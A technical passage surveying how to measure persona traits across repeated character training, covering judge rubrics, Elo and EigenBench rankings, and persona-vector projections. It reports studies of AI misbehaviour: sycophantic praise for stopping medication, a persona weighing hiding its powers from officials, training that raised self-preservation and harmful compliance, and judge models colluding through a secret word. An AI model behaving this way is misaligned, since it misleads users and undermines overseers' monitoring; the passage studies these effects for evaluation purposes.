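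None of these studies measured self-reports and behaviour before and after a round of character training. There is reason to expect such training to widen the gap between them, because most of the transcripts in Maiya and colleagues' introspection stage were self-reflections. Training on these teaches a model to call itself playful, which is close to what a questionnaire measures. Suppose self-rated playfulness rises from 3.4 to 4.6 over three rounds while a judge's score for ordinary answers goes from 48 to 50. The model has most likely learned a new description of itself. A questionnaire is useful for detecting this, as long as researchers don't report its score as the trait's intensity.

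Scenarios can cover the same content as a questionnaire without asking the model to rate itself. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned 155 questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice and the model can recommend either of two opposite actions. Each model answered every situation 20 times in its own words, and a judge model only had to pick which recommendation the answer matched. The judge's labels agreed with the researchers' own on all 100 answers in a random sample. Here too, the models' self-reports predicted their advice poorly. Many models endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended impulsive acts.

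Scenarios can miss gradual changes in a trait across rounds. Even in situations where people split evenly, a model's 20 answers to the same situation agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Most situations therefore score close to 0% or 100%, and a moderate change in the trait may flip only a few of them. The evaluator needs hundreds of situations to detect a gradual change.

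### Rating open answers with a judge model

A judge model works from a rubric, which is a written description of what the scores mean. Roe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, as their judge, and they did not simply take the number that it printed. They retrieved the 20 most likely first tokens of its reply, kept those that were whole numbers from 1 to 100, and averaged them by probability:

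$$s = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the number $k$. In their example, the judge gives 0.4 to "75", 0.3 to "80" and 0.2 to "70", so the score is $(30 + 24 + 14)/0.9$, or about 75.6. If the probabilities of "75" and "80" were swapped for a slightly more playful answer, the most likely number would jump from 75 to 80, but the weighted score would rise only from 75.6 to 76.1, which reflects the small change much better.

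The average can also hide a judge's uncertainty. A judge that gives half its probability to 20 and half to 90 produces a score of 55, which looks like moderate playfulness but means that the judge was split between reading the answer as a joke and reading it as serious. Saving the spread of each score helps, as does saving the total probability that fell on numbers, which may be very low if the judge was about to refuse. If a provider does not provide probabilities, or the judge reasons before it scores, the evaluator can ask for the rating many times and average the results. Contreras found a correlation of 0.999 between the two methods for questionnaire answers from seven models.

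Coherence needs its own rating, with instructions that don't mention the trait. Otherwise a judge model may score a muddled answer too high because it is funny, or a clear one too low because it is dull. Evaluators can discard incoherent answers before averaging the trait scores, but if the discarded share grows from 2% to 30% over the rounds, the averages are no longer comparable. Reporting the trait score with and without those answers, along with the share discarded, is safer. A coherence score is also a poor measure of whether an answer is sensible. Some of Roe and colleagues' sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

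### A rubric for playfulness

An instruction to rate playfulness from 1 to 100 doesn't define what 60 means, and it implies that more playfulness is better. Written anchor points fix both problems. The example responses below are all to a user whose cat keeps sitting on the keyboard.

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No playfulness. | "Put a warm bed beside the desk and reward the cat for using it." |
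| 30 | Slight. One light phrase that a reader might not notice. | "Cats know a warm seat when they see one. Put a heated bed beside the desk and reward the cat for using it." |
| 60 | Fitting. The humour comes from the user's situation, and the advice is as easy to find as in a plain answer. | "Your keyboard is warm and gets all your attention, so it's the best seat in the house. Put a heated bed beside the desk, and pay rent in treats." |
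| 80 | Overdone. The jokes compete with the advice, or one joke runs on too long. | "The furry project manager strikes again! Before his next paw-formance review, offer His Fluffiness a heated throne by the desk, with treats as salary and naps as pension." |
| 100 | Caricature. The jokes replace the advice. | "Meow-day! The keyboard has fallen! All hail Emperor Whiskers, Lord of the Space Bar!" |

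The rubric should include instructions for the judge to ignore length and whether the advice is correct, and to use the numbers between the anchors. The anchors give a target range of 55 to 70 a definite meaning, and a rise from 62 to 78 is a move towards overdone playfulness.

Whether playfulness fits also depends on the request. One light phrase is harmless in an answer about a cat and jarring in a reply to someone whose father has just died, but it would score about 30 in both. The judge should therefore rate separately whether each reply is less playful than the request calls for, about right, or too playful. The share of "too playful" replies then includes playfulness on prompts where the trait doesn't belong. A single rating from 1 to 100 of how good the playfulness is would not work, because a bland answer and a manic one might both get 40, and a model that grew past its target would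 seem to have returned to its starting point.

### How judges go wrong, and how to catch it

Planted responses are the easiest check on a judge. To check playfulness scores, the evaluator takes ten plain answers, writes increasingly playful versions of each that differ in nothing else, and has several people score the versions on the rubric. The judge scores them in every session, mixed in with the real answers. Suppose people place one set at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the judge returns 24, 45, 71, 92 and 95. The order is right, but the judge barely separates the top two versions. A model that went from 80 to 100 between rounds would show a rise of only 3 points and look stable. This ceiling effect is hard to see in real answers because a trait that is being maintained also gives flat scores. The evaluator can rewrite the rubric's upper anchors until the planted scores spread out, or use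 pairwise choices, which have no top score.

Planted pairs can also test whether a judge rewards quantity. For example, an answer with one joke can be extended with three neutral sentences of advice in one version and three more jokes in another. A judge that follows the rubric should give the version with added advice about the same score as the original. The effect of length seems to depend on the trait. Contreras used three judge models and found that their ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, against 0.44 for human ratings. The judge models' ratings of responsiveness had almost nothing to do with length or formatting. Each trait therefore needs its own test, and plotting score against answer length within a single round is a quick way to start.

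Judges can also favour text from their own family of models, so Contreras never let a judge rate models from its own provider. In self-generated training the family is harder to identify, because a student may have learned its style from another developer's model. GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher in Maiya and colleagues' pipeline, was also the judge when they measured which traits the trained models preferred to express. It may therefore have easily recognised poetic or sarcastic writing in its own style. That would not invalidate their results, since the same judge rated the models before and after training, but it could make the change look larger than a reader would find it. The remedy is to add a second judge from a family that wrote none of the training data. If the score rises by 12 points with the GLM judge and 4 with the outside judge, the evaluator should read the answers on which they disagree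 most rather than average the two results.

The problem is worse when the judge also helped with the training, for example by filtering the transcripts, supplying the reward, or learning to score from the same outputs. Each round then selects for whatever that judge scores highly, even by mistake, so the scores are almost guaranteed to rise. If OpenAI had measured the Nerdy personality's success with the reward that favoured goblins, the model's growing habit of mentioning them would have counted as progress. A judge used for measurement should not help produce or choose the training data.

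Adding a second judge model does not reveal errors that all the judges share. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with Contreras's judges but at only 0.18 with people who rated answers from the same set. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that it worked. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04, without correction for the other traits), so it is more a reason for caution than an established effect. Still, agreement between automated measures is weak evidence that any of them matches people's ratings.

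Human ratings of a subsample are the best check, and they are not very expensive. Contreras's 151 raters were paid $2.50 a session and produced 906 ratings, which comes to about $380 before any platform fees. The evaluator can mix 100 answers from round 0 with 100 from the last round and have three people rate each one on the judge's rubric without knowing which round it came from. If the answers' averaged ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the change between rounds is about 2.8 points. If the judge's average score rises from 48 to 66 and the raters' average rises from 50 to 58, the trait has probably grown, but by about half as much as the judge's scores suggest.

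Human raters also need practice, since their agreement on single answers in Contreras's study was modest even after two practice items with feedback. The planted responses are useful for training raters as well as for testing judge models.

### Checking that a score still means the same thing

Freezing the judge, prompts and rubric keeps the instrument the same, and scoring all the saved answers in one shuffled batch, with the round hidden, also helps. These precautions don't guarantee that the instrument measures the same thing after the model changes. That requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that two respondents with the same level of a trait should get the same expected score on each item, whichever group they belong to. Here the groups are the rounds, and the items are questionnaire statements or test prompts.

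If a model became more extraverted, its agreement with the questionnaire item "talkative" should rise and its agreement with the reversed item "reserved" should fall by a similar amount. If both rise, the model has become more likely to agree with items in general. Contreras found only small gaps between regular and reversed items, but the boldness and verbosity scales had kept few reversed items, so the test is weak for those traits. What an item measures can also depend on which models answer it. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity items no longer grouped together in the same way, although the items for the other traits still did.

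For judge scores, the evaluator can look at the change on each prompt. Suppose five prompts rise by 6, 9, 7, 8 and 45 points. The average is 15, enough to count as amplification under Roe and colleagues' rule, but without the last prompt it is 7.5. Perhaps the model now tells the same joke about toast whenever someone mentions a toaster. If so, that prompt now measures one memorised joke rather than general playfulness. The evaluator should first use the round 0 trial run to see how much single prompts vary by chance, then report the average with and without the prompts that stand out. These prompts should not be dropped silently, because a joke that recurs across one kind of request is also a finding.

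The evaluator can test the judge more directly by comparing its scores for round 0 and round 5 answers that people rated between 50 and 60. If the judge gives the earlier answers an average of 56 and the later ones 68, its reaction to the new style may account for as much as 12 points of the apparent rise. Some of that gap could come from errors in the human ratings. If round 5 really is more playful overall, more of its answers in the 50 to 60 range will have deserved a higher rating, so even a perfect judge would score them somewhat higher. Averaging more raters per answer reduces this effect. Planted responses avoid it if some of them imitate the style of the later rounds at a known level of playfulness.

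## Ranking traits and checkpoints by pairwise choice

In a pairwise test, a judge picks the better of two options, and a formula turns thousands of picks into scores with no fixed maximum. The options can be two traits that one model might express, which shows what the model leans towards, or two models' answers to the same prompt, which shows whose answer fits a constitution better. Both kinds of score depend on what else was in the comparison, so changes between rounds are easy to misread.

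### The revealed-preference test

Maiya and colleagues ranked traits by which ones a model chooses to express. They ran the test as follows:

1. Software draws two traits at random from a list of 144 single words, such as "pedantic", "supportive" and "calm".
2. A system prompt tells the model to answer in the manner of one of the two, without stating or justifying its choice.
3. The model answers a random prompt from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT.
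4. A judge model reads the answer and names the trait that the model picked. That trait wins the contest.

After 25,000 contests, they calculated an Elo score for each trait. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A trait that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 400 points should win 91%.

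The 144 traits form 10,296 pairs, so each pair is compared only two or three times. But each trait is in about 350 comparisons, which gives its score a standard error of roughly 20 points. A single trait's score therefore has to change by more than about 50 points between two rounds for noise to be an unlikely explanation, and by more than that if the evaluator picked the trait from the full list after seeing the scores.

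Maiya and colleagues repeated the test with three instructions, which asked the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like itself, or a trait at random. The random version is a useful control for repeated training. A model that followed it perfectly would give every trait about the same score, so any strong ranking under it reflects a tendency the model can't suppress when instructed to.

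Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B was more methodical and formal, Llama 3.1 8B more colloquial, and Gemma 3 4B more excitable and even anxious. After training on the loving constitution, the three models' trait rankings became much more alike. The average Spearman correlation between models, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, rose from 0.44 to 0.87. The spread of trait scores also widened sharply in all three models.

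The test could also distinguish similar personas. In Llama, the flourishing and loving constitutions both reduced traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing model leaned more towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving model became more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned persona moved in the opposite direction, becoming more argumentative and less remorseful.

Because the constitutions describe only wanted behavior, Maiya and colleagues took the fall in opposing traits as a sign that the models had learned the spirit of the text. But every contest has one winner and one loser, so the average score is fixed and some of that fall is unavoidable. If ten traits gain 200 points each, the other 134 must lose about 15 points each on average. So a 15-point fall in "formal" is not evidence that training suppressed formality, but a 200-point fall in "arrogant" is far larger than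 the fixed average requires.

The convergence between models also has simpler causes than a shared character. The same model was teacher and judge for all three. A wider spread of scores raises the correlation by itself, because the noise stays about the same size. If a model's true scores had a standard deviation of 25 points and the noise one of 20, two runs of the same model would correlate at about 0.61. With a true standard deviation of 100 points, they would correlate at 0.96. Running the test twice on each untrained model would show how much noise lowered the starting correlation of 0.44.

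### Why a wider spread is a sign of intensity

A model with no preference between two traits picks each about half the time, so their scores are close together. The more consistently it picks one, the further apart the scores are. If a gap grows from 100 points to 200, the model has gone from choosing the higher-scoring trait 64% of the time to 76%. The spread of all 144 scores therefore measures how consistent the model's choices are, whichever traits it prefers.

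A rank correlation cannot show whether preferences have become stronger. If every gap between trait scores doubled from round 0 to round 1, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1, even though every preference had strengthened. Evaluators therefore need to track both the correlation with round 0 and the spread of the scores. A high correlation with a growing spread means the same character is getting stronger, while a falling correlation with a steady spread means the character is changing into a different one.

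The spread can also grow because the traits become easier to recognise. Suppose a model picks "playful" over "formal" 90% of the time, and the judge identifies the chosen trait correctly 80% of the time. Playful then wins 74% of contests, a gap of about 182 points. If the next round's model makes the same choices but expresses them so plainly that the judge is right 95% of the time, playful wins 86% and the gap grows to about 315 points. The trait shows more strongly, but the model's preferences haven't changed.

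The opposite error is possible at the top of the range. Elo has no maximum score, but the test distinguishes poorly between traits that almost always win. A trait that wins 99% of its contests against average opponents leads them by about 800 points, and one that wins 99.9% leads by about 1,200. With 350 contests, that 400-point gap corresponds to a difference of about three losses.

### How EigenBench compares models

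*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) ranks models instead of traits, by having the models judge one another. Each run needs a population of models, a constitution and a set of scenarios.

1. Two models answer the same scenario. Neither sees the constitution.
2. A third model, acting as judge, reads the constitution and writes a reflection on each answer separately.
3. The judge then sees both answers with its reflections. For each statement in the constitution, it picks the better answer or declares a tie, without knowing which models wrote them.
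4. It also compares them in the reverse order. If it contradicts itself, the result counts as a tie.
5. A statistical model fits all these results and estimates how often each judge would pick each model's answer as the best in the whole population.

These estimates form the trust matrix $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the share of the time that judge $i$ would pick model $j$. Each model's trust score $t_j$ is then a weighted average of the judges' opinions, in which the weights are the judges' own trust scores:

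$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j t_j = 1.$$

The definition is circular because each judge's choices are weighted by its own score, but it has exactly one solution. In an invented example, a playful model and a plain one are judged against a constitution about playfulness. The playful model picks its own answers 70% of the time, and the plain model picks the playful model's answers 40% of the time. A simple average would give the playful model a score of 0.55. EigenBench gives it 0.57 because the playful model's choices count for more.

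This weighting assumes that a model closer to the constitution is also a better judge of it. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness but doubt it for plain speaking. The assumption is weakest for a malicious persona, since a model trained to mislead has no obvious reason to judge honestly.

To make the results easier to read, they convert trust into an Elo-style score, where $N$ is the number of models:

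$$\text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400 \log_{10}(N\,t_j).$$

One test of the method used a single character-trained model, Maiya and colleagues' loving version of Llama 3.1 8B. The original Llama scored 1426, the lowest of six models. The trained version scored 1573, about the same as the original with the loving constitution in its prompt (1579). In a separate check on kindness, seven people, including some of the researchers, compared answers from eight larger models. The language models' verdicts matched each person's about as closely as the people's matched one another's.

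### Eleven personas on eleven constitutions

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) used EigenBench to measure how training a model on one constitution changes its standing on others. The researchers took 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each character-trained on a different constitution from the open pipeline. For each constitution, they ran EigenBench on the same 15 models: the 11 trained models, the untrained one, and Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro as references. This gave an 11-by-11 matrix of gains and losses relative to the untrained model.

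Training raised the 11 models' scores on their own constitutions by an average of 156 points. The table lists the main results, with the ratio of trust scores that each gain implies.

| Model trained on | Scored on | Change from untrained model | Trust compared with untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | +241 | 4.0 times |
| Humor | Humor | +226 | 3.7 times |
| Mathematical | Mathematical | +223 | 3.6 times |
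| Misalignment | Misalignment | +115 | 1.9 times |
| Goodness | Goodness | +15 | 1.1 times |
| Sarcasm | Misalignment | +140 | 2.2 times |
| Misalignment | Sarcasm | +52 | 1.3 times |

The flourishing persona, which the paper calls "goodness", gained slightly on that trait, while every other persona, including the loving one, lost points on it. The researchers suggest that Qwen was already close to its limit on goodness because its original post-training had taught it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so further training could only move it away from that limit.

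It is unclear whether these figures include a self-generated round. The main text says the models are the ones Maiya and colleagues published, which have been through introspection. The appendix says the matrix uses checkpoints from the end of DPO, before introspection, and lists training settings that differ from the published ones. If the appendix is right, the matrix describes round 0 of a repeated-training experiment, and the 156 points are due to the teacher.

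### What a gain of 156 points means

Because the score is a logarithm, a difference between two models in the same run depends only on the ratio of their trust scores:

$$\frac{t_{\text{trained}}}{t_{\text{untrained}}} = 10^{156/400} \approx 2.45.$$

Trust is how often a model's answer would count as the best of all 15 models' answers. If the untrained model scored 1450, its trust would be 5%, and a gain of 156 points would raise that to only about 12%.

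The chess formula converts 156 points into a 71% win rate, which is correct only if judges never declare a tie. If all the judges agree, the other 14 models are equally good, and two equally good answers tie a third of the time, the same 156 points correspond to winning about 61% of direct comparisons, tying 27% and losing 12%. A developer who wants a win rate should count wins, ties and losses directly.

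### Sarcasm and misalignment

The most surprising entry is the sarcastic model's +140 on the misalignment constitution, above the +115 of the model trained to be malicious. The researchers conclude that a harmless-looking style can generalise into harmful behavior, but the judge may have taken sarcastic answers literally. In one sample scenario, an AI system that manages traffic has to decide whether to hide its growing powers from city officials. The sarcastic model replied that nothing says ethical governance like becoming "an autonomous traffic dictator". Most readers would take this as mockery of the plan, but the judge took it as a preference for deception and harm.

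When the researchers gave the untrained model the sarcasm constitution as a prompt, its misalignment score did not rise in the same way, and judges described its irony as an act. However, the misalignment-trained model was among the top scorers on sarcasm, as were three versions of a larger Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice. The link between sarcasm and misalignment may therefore be real, but the 25-point lead is a ratio of only about 1.15 in trust, and the judges included the trained models themselves. People could settle whether the sarcastic answers recommend anything harmful by reading a sample of them.

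The choice of scenarios may matter as much here as the choice of judge. All the prompts came from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of moral dilemmas written by a language model, and each run used 200 of them. A model has many chances to be ruthless in such dilemmas but few to use a mathematical analogy, and the researchers acknowledge that the dilemmas may suit some constitutions poorly. Chang and colleagues found that changing the scenarios can change a score substantially. On kindness, Grok 4 scored 1468 with questions from Reddit and 1559 with prompts that volunteers had written to a chatbot, which moved it from fourth to second among five models.

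### Prompted personas

The researchers also computed the whole matrix for the untrained model, prompting it with each constitution. Prompting worked well for humor, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm. Prompting with the mathematical constitution scored −26 on that constitution, while training on it scored +223. The misalignment prompt raised the model's goodness score, because the model did not follow the prompt and gave careful ethical answers.

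One reference suggested earlier for repeated training, the initial model with the constitution in its prompt, is therefore useful only for traits that the prompt can bring out. For the mathematical persona, that reference would rank below the untrained model, and any successful training would look like runaway growth.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers combined three trained personas with three prompts. Leaving out any interaction between training and prompt, training accounted for 95% of the variation in scores on the loving constitution, 71% on sarcasm and 43% on misalignment, and the prompt accounted for the rest. A loving prompt reversed most of the effect of the misalignment and sarcasm training. A system prompt left over from deployment could therefore hide an off-target trait in one persona and barely affect the measurements of another.

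### The loving persona from checkpoint to checkpoint

The part of the study closest to a repeated-training audit tracks the loving persona through the pipeline. The researchers saved several checkpoints during DPO and introspection and scored each one on ten constitutions, setting the average of the three reference models to 1500 each time.

Most of the gain on the loving constitution came early in DPO, and some intermediate checkpoints scored higher than the last one of that stage. Introspection then changed the trait again, and its final checkpoint had the highest loving score of all. One self-generated round therefore amplified the target trait, but this is a single result from one persona, one base model and apparently one training run. Progress within a stage also isn't steady, so a developer who tests only the end of each round could miss a peak.

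The other scores also changed. DPO lowered the model's goodness score but raised its lovingness score, and the checkpoints scored differently on the remaining constitutions. A table with one column per round and one row per constitution, including constitutions not used in training, would be useful for tracking these changes over several rounds.

### Off-target changes on an absolute scale

Rankings alone cannot show whether a trait moved up because it became stronger or because its competitors became weaker. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured off-target changes with a judge that scored each of 24 traits separately from 0 to 100, so a higher score for one trait did not force others down. They pushed two versions of Qwen3.5-9B and a much larger Nemotron model towards each trait in turn, using up to four methods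 per model: system prompts, examples in the prompt, SFT and a form of reinforcement learning.

Across 237 successful runs, the typical off-target change was about a quarter as large as the change in the target trait. Stronger training on the target was associated with larger side effects, which matters for any procedure that repeats the training. Training on some harmless targets also raised worrying traits in all three models. SFT on cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and SFT on claiming to be sentient raised self-preservation.

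Control runs by Hunter and colleagues suggest another explanation for the losses on goodness. They fine-tuned the models on data that targeted nothing in particular, and the traits of Qwen3.5-9B still shifted by about half as much as in a typical off-target change. Averaged over all targets, SFT moved that model towards its base version from before post-training. It refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. If Qwen 2.5 7B reacts the same way, training it on almost any persona's constitution would lower its goodness score. The control branch suggested earlier would separate this general drift from the effect of a particular character.

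Side effects measured with one training method also poorly predict those of another. Among models trained with SFT, the side effects in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in the others. Between SFT and reinforcement learning on the same model, the correlation was only 0.42. A matrix built from DPO checkpoints may therefore be a poor guide to later rounds that use SFT. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once and only spot-checked the judge against people, but a second judge model ranked the answers very similarly.

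### Keeping the comparison fixed between rounds

Trust scores add up to 1 in every run, so a model's score can fall just because a stronger one joined the population. If each round had its own run, the scores would have no common reference point. The usual remedy is to include the same anchor models in every run and shift all the scores so that the anchors average 1500. Suppose the round 2 and round 4 models both score 1540 in separate runs, but the anchors average 1480 in the first run and 1510 in the second. After the shift, round 2 scores 1560 and round 4 scores 1530, a fall of 30 points.

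Even with anchoring, a model's rating can depend on which other models are in the comparison. When Chang and colleagues added two models to a group of four and held the average rating of the original four fixed, Grok 4's rating still fell from 1501 to 1478. Scoring all the saved checkpoints in one run at the end is safer where possible. The anchors should also cover the range that the trait might reach. Three general-purpose assistants will lose nearly every comparison on poetry to a poetic model, and such one-sided results reveal little about whether round 4 is more poetic than round 3. Saved answers from round 0 and from a deliberately exaggerated version of the persona would be better anchors for the two ends of the range.

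Judges can favour their own family's style, so checkpoints from successive rounds of one model's training make a poor panel. Chang and colleagues tested a similar weakness by telling some models to use a secret word and to prefer answers containing it. These models' scores rose rapidly as more copies were added, while the other models kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. In a repeated-training audit, the checkpoints should only write answers, and a fixed set of outside models should judge them. Weighting those judges equally, as *Side Effects of Character Training* suggests for malicious personas, also avoids assuming that the most playful model is the best judge of playfulness.

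## Projecting a model's activations onto a persona direction

Projection uses a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it reads or writes, whereas word counts, style distances and judge scores use text the model has already written. It requires the weights, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models, but it takes little compute because each prompt needs one pass through the model and no judge has to score the result.

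A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input and adds to. The list has 3,584 numbers in Qwen 2.5 7B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. We can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many traits correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, moving the point one way along the sycophancy direction makes the model's answer more sycophantic, and moving it the other way makes the answer less so.

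### Extracting a direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues published the standard recipe in 2025, in a paper called *Persona Vectors*. With the details that *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives, it would work like this for playfulness:

1. A strong language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in a pair might ask for playful answers and the other for strictly serious ones.
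2. The model under study answers half of the questions ten times under each prompt, which produces 1,000 answers on each side. The other 20 questions are for testing.
3. A judge model scores the answers, with all the weaknesses that judge models have, and the researchers discard answers that don't match their prompt.
4. For each remaining answer, software averages the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens.

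The persona direction is the difference between the average playful answer, $\bar h^{+}$, and the average serious one, $\bar h^{-}$, scaled to length 1:

$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}.$$

The subtraction removes what the two sides share, such as the topics of the questions. Step 3 matters because models often ignore or refuse such prompts. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) kept a pair of answers only if the one meant to show the trait scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other scored below 50.

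### The projection and the shift

To measure a round, the evaluator runs the same prompts through the round $k$ model, averages the activations into $\bar h_k$, and computes

$$s_k = \bar h_k \cdot d, \qquad \Delta s_k = s_k - s_0 = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d.$$

The projection $s_k$ is how far the model's average state lies along the direction, and $\Delta s_k$ is the shift that training caused.

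Suppose a model has only three numbers per token, the playfulness direction is $d = (1, 2, 2)/3$, and training has moved the average activation by $(3, 0, 3)$. The projected shift is $(3 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 + 3 \times 2)/3 = 3$. The part of the movement along the direction is $3d = (1, 2, 2)$, which leaves a remainder of $(3, 0, 3) - (1, 2, 2) = (2, -2, 1)$, with length $\sqrt{4 + 4 + 1} = 3$. So the average activation moved as far perpendicular to the playfulness direction as along it. A shift of exactly $(1, 2, 2)$ would have the same projection and no remainder, so an evaluator should report both the projection and the length of the remainder.

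The control branch suggested earlier, trained on transcripts written without a constitution, is a better baseline than chance for a shift along a persona direction, because training does not move models at random. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on several datasets and found that, depending on the model, a single direction accounted for 37% to 78% of the variation among the resulting shifts. The projection onto any persona direction that happens to overlap with that common direction will change after almost any training. A random movement in 3,584 dimensions typically has a projection only about a sixtieth of its length, so almost any measured shift would look large compared with chance.

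The evaluator also has to decide which tokens' activations to use. Nghiem and colleagues used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the length and wording of the answer could not affect the result. Averaging over the answer's tokens measures the trait as the model expresses it, but combines two effects, because a later model both writes different text and processes text differently. Feeding the round 0 answers to the round 5 model separates the two effects. If the shift is 3 on the model's own answers and 0.5 on the round 0 answers, most of the shift comes from changes in what the model writes.

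### How closely the shift follows behaviour

Chen and colleagues used shifts in activations along persona directions to monitor and predict personality changes caused by fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues tested the idea on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful text, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They extracted the directions once from each model, before fine-tuning, and measured the shift every ten training steps. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

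On datasets not used for calibration, an "evil" direction made with Chen and colleagues' recipe missed 8 of 217 dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 64 of 251 safe ones. Seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, used together, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 5. That result came from the best of three statistical models for turning shifts into predictions; the simplest missed 36 and wrongly flagged 53.

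Seven directions for style, including humor and warmth, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, not much better than the 43.9% that random directions missed. A developer who tracks only the traits in a playful or loving constitution could therefore easily miss a safety problem.

In 24 dangerous runs, the alarm went off before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Because it rarely came early, its practical use is to pick out the checkpoints that deserve a full behavioural test. None of these runs trained a model to be playful or warm, so a developer should plot the shift against the judge's score to check the link for the trait in question. Five rounds give only five points, so it helps to save several checkpoints within each round.

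### Screening a round's data before training on it

The same calculation can score a batch of text before any model trains on it. For a self-generated round, the evaluator feeds each transcript to the frozen round 0 model, averages the activations over the assistant's tokens, and projects the average onto the direction. If the first two batches average 2.0 and 2.1 and the third averages 3.4, the developer can read the highest-scoring transcripts in the third batch, then remove some or have the model write new ones.

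The transcripts should be in the format that training will use, without the constitution. *Neural Transparency* (2025) found that projections rose roughly linearly with the trait level requested in the system prompt, so a constitution left in the context could raise the reading by itself. Self-reflections and conversations need separate averages because they cover different subjects.

To predict how strongly training on a batch will shift the next model, the evaluator needs a baseline to compare with the batch's average of 3.4. The baseline is the average projection of the answers that the model about to be trained gives to the same prompts without the constitution. If the transcripts project 1.5 higher than those answers, training on them should shift the model towards the trait. In Roe and colleagues' loop, the transcripts are themselves such answers, so the gap should be close to zero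 under continued SFT. For a DPO round, the relevant gap is between the chosen and rejected responses.

Projecting activations onto persona directions can easily miss what matters. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two training corpora that implanted the same false facts in different ways. It projected Qwen3.6-27B's activations on both corpora onto directions for eight undesirable traits, using directions that had separated held-out examples perfectly. Overconfidence, Machiavellianism and hallucination hardly differed between the corpora, while evil and callousness differed in the opposite way from what would have marked the first corpus as worse. Only the difference in sycophancy was consistent across facts, and the paper does not consider it a clean sign of misalignment. The paper also notes that the method measures only traits chosen in advance. A playfulness direction would probably count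 an idle goblin metaphor as ordinary playfulness, so an open search for overused words should run on the same transcripts.

### Keeping the round 0 direction or extracting a new one

With one round of training, there is little reason to extract the persona direction twice. Over five rounds, the way the model represents playfulness may change. The evaluator then has to choose between keeping the original direction, which may no longer match that representation, and extracting a new one each round, which means measuring each round along a different direction.

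Using the round 0 direction throughout makes projections comparable across rounds, but it can miss new forms of the trait. If playfulness meant light wordplay at round 0 and absurd creature metaphors by round 5, some of the growth may be in other directions, which this projection doesn't measure.

A newly extracted direction still matches the trait if training has moved the trait's representation, but it does not capture anything the model now does under every prompt. The method subtracts activations on serious answers from activations on playful ones. If the round 5 model is breezy and informal even when the prompt asks it to be serious, informality appears in both sets of answers, and the subtraction removes the kind of change an evaluator would most want to find.

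Here is an example with two numbers per token, in which the round 0 direction is $(1, 0)$ and the direction extracted at round 5 is $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the cosine between them is 0.8. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.)

| Movement from round 0 to round 5 | Shift on the round 0 direction | Shift on the round 5 direction |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 5.0 | 4.6 |
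| (2, 6) | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| (6, −6) | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The two directions give similar shifts for the model that moved by (5, 1). The movement of (2, 6) is modest along the old direction and large along the new one, which suggests that the trait has grown in a new form. For (6, −6), the trait appears strongly amplified along the old direction, but most of the movement is along a direction that no longer separates playful answers from serious ones. An evaluator with only one of the two columns would misjudge at least one of these models, so it is best to report both shifts and the cosine.

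The averages from two rounds need to be projected onto the same direction before they are subtracted. If the round 0 average is (50, 20), its projection is 50 on the old direction and 52 on the new one. Measuring each round on its own direction would therefore show a rise of 2 even if the average had not changed.

The cosine also needs a noise floor, because re-extracting a direction from an unchanged model gives a slightly different result. When Nghiem and colleagues did this using only three of the five prompts on each side, the average cosine with the original direction was 0.94. When another model paraphrased the prompts, the average was 0.88 and the lowest value was 0.65. A cosine of 0.9 between round 0 and round 5 may therefore reflect only extraction noise. Extracting the round 0 direction twice, from different halves of the questions, shows how much agreement to expect when the model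 hasn't changed.

An old direction can still work even if its cosine with the new one is low. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final one, yet directions from early checkpoints could still change the finished assistant's behaviour. Pretraining changes a model far more than a few rounds of character training do, so a direction is unlikely to rotate that much between rounds.

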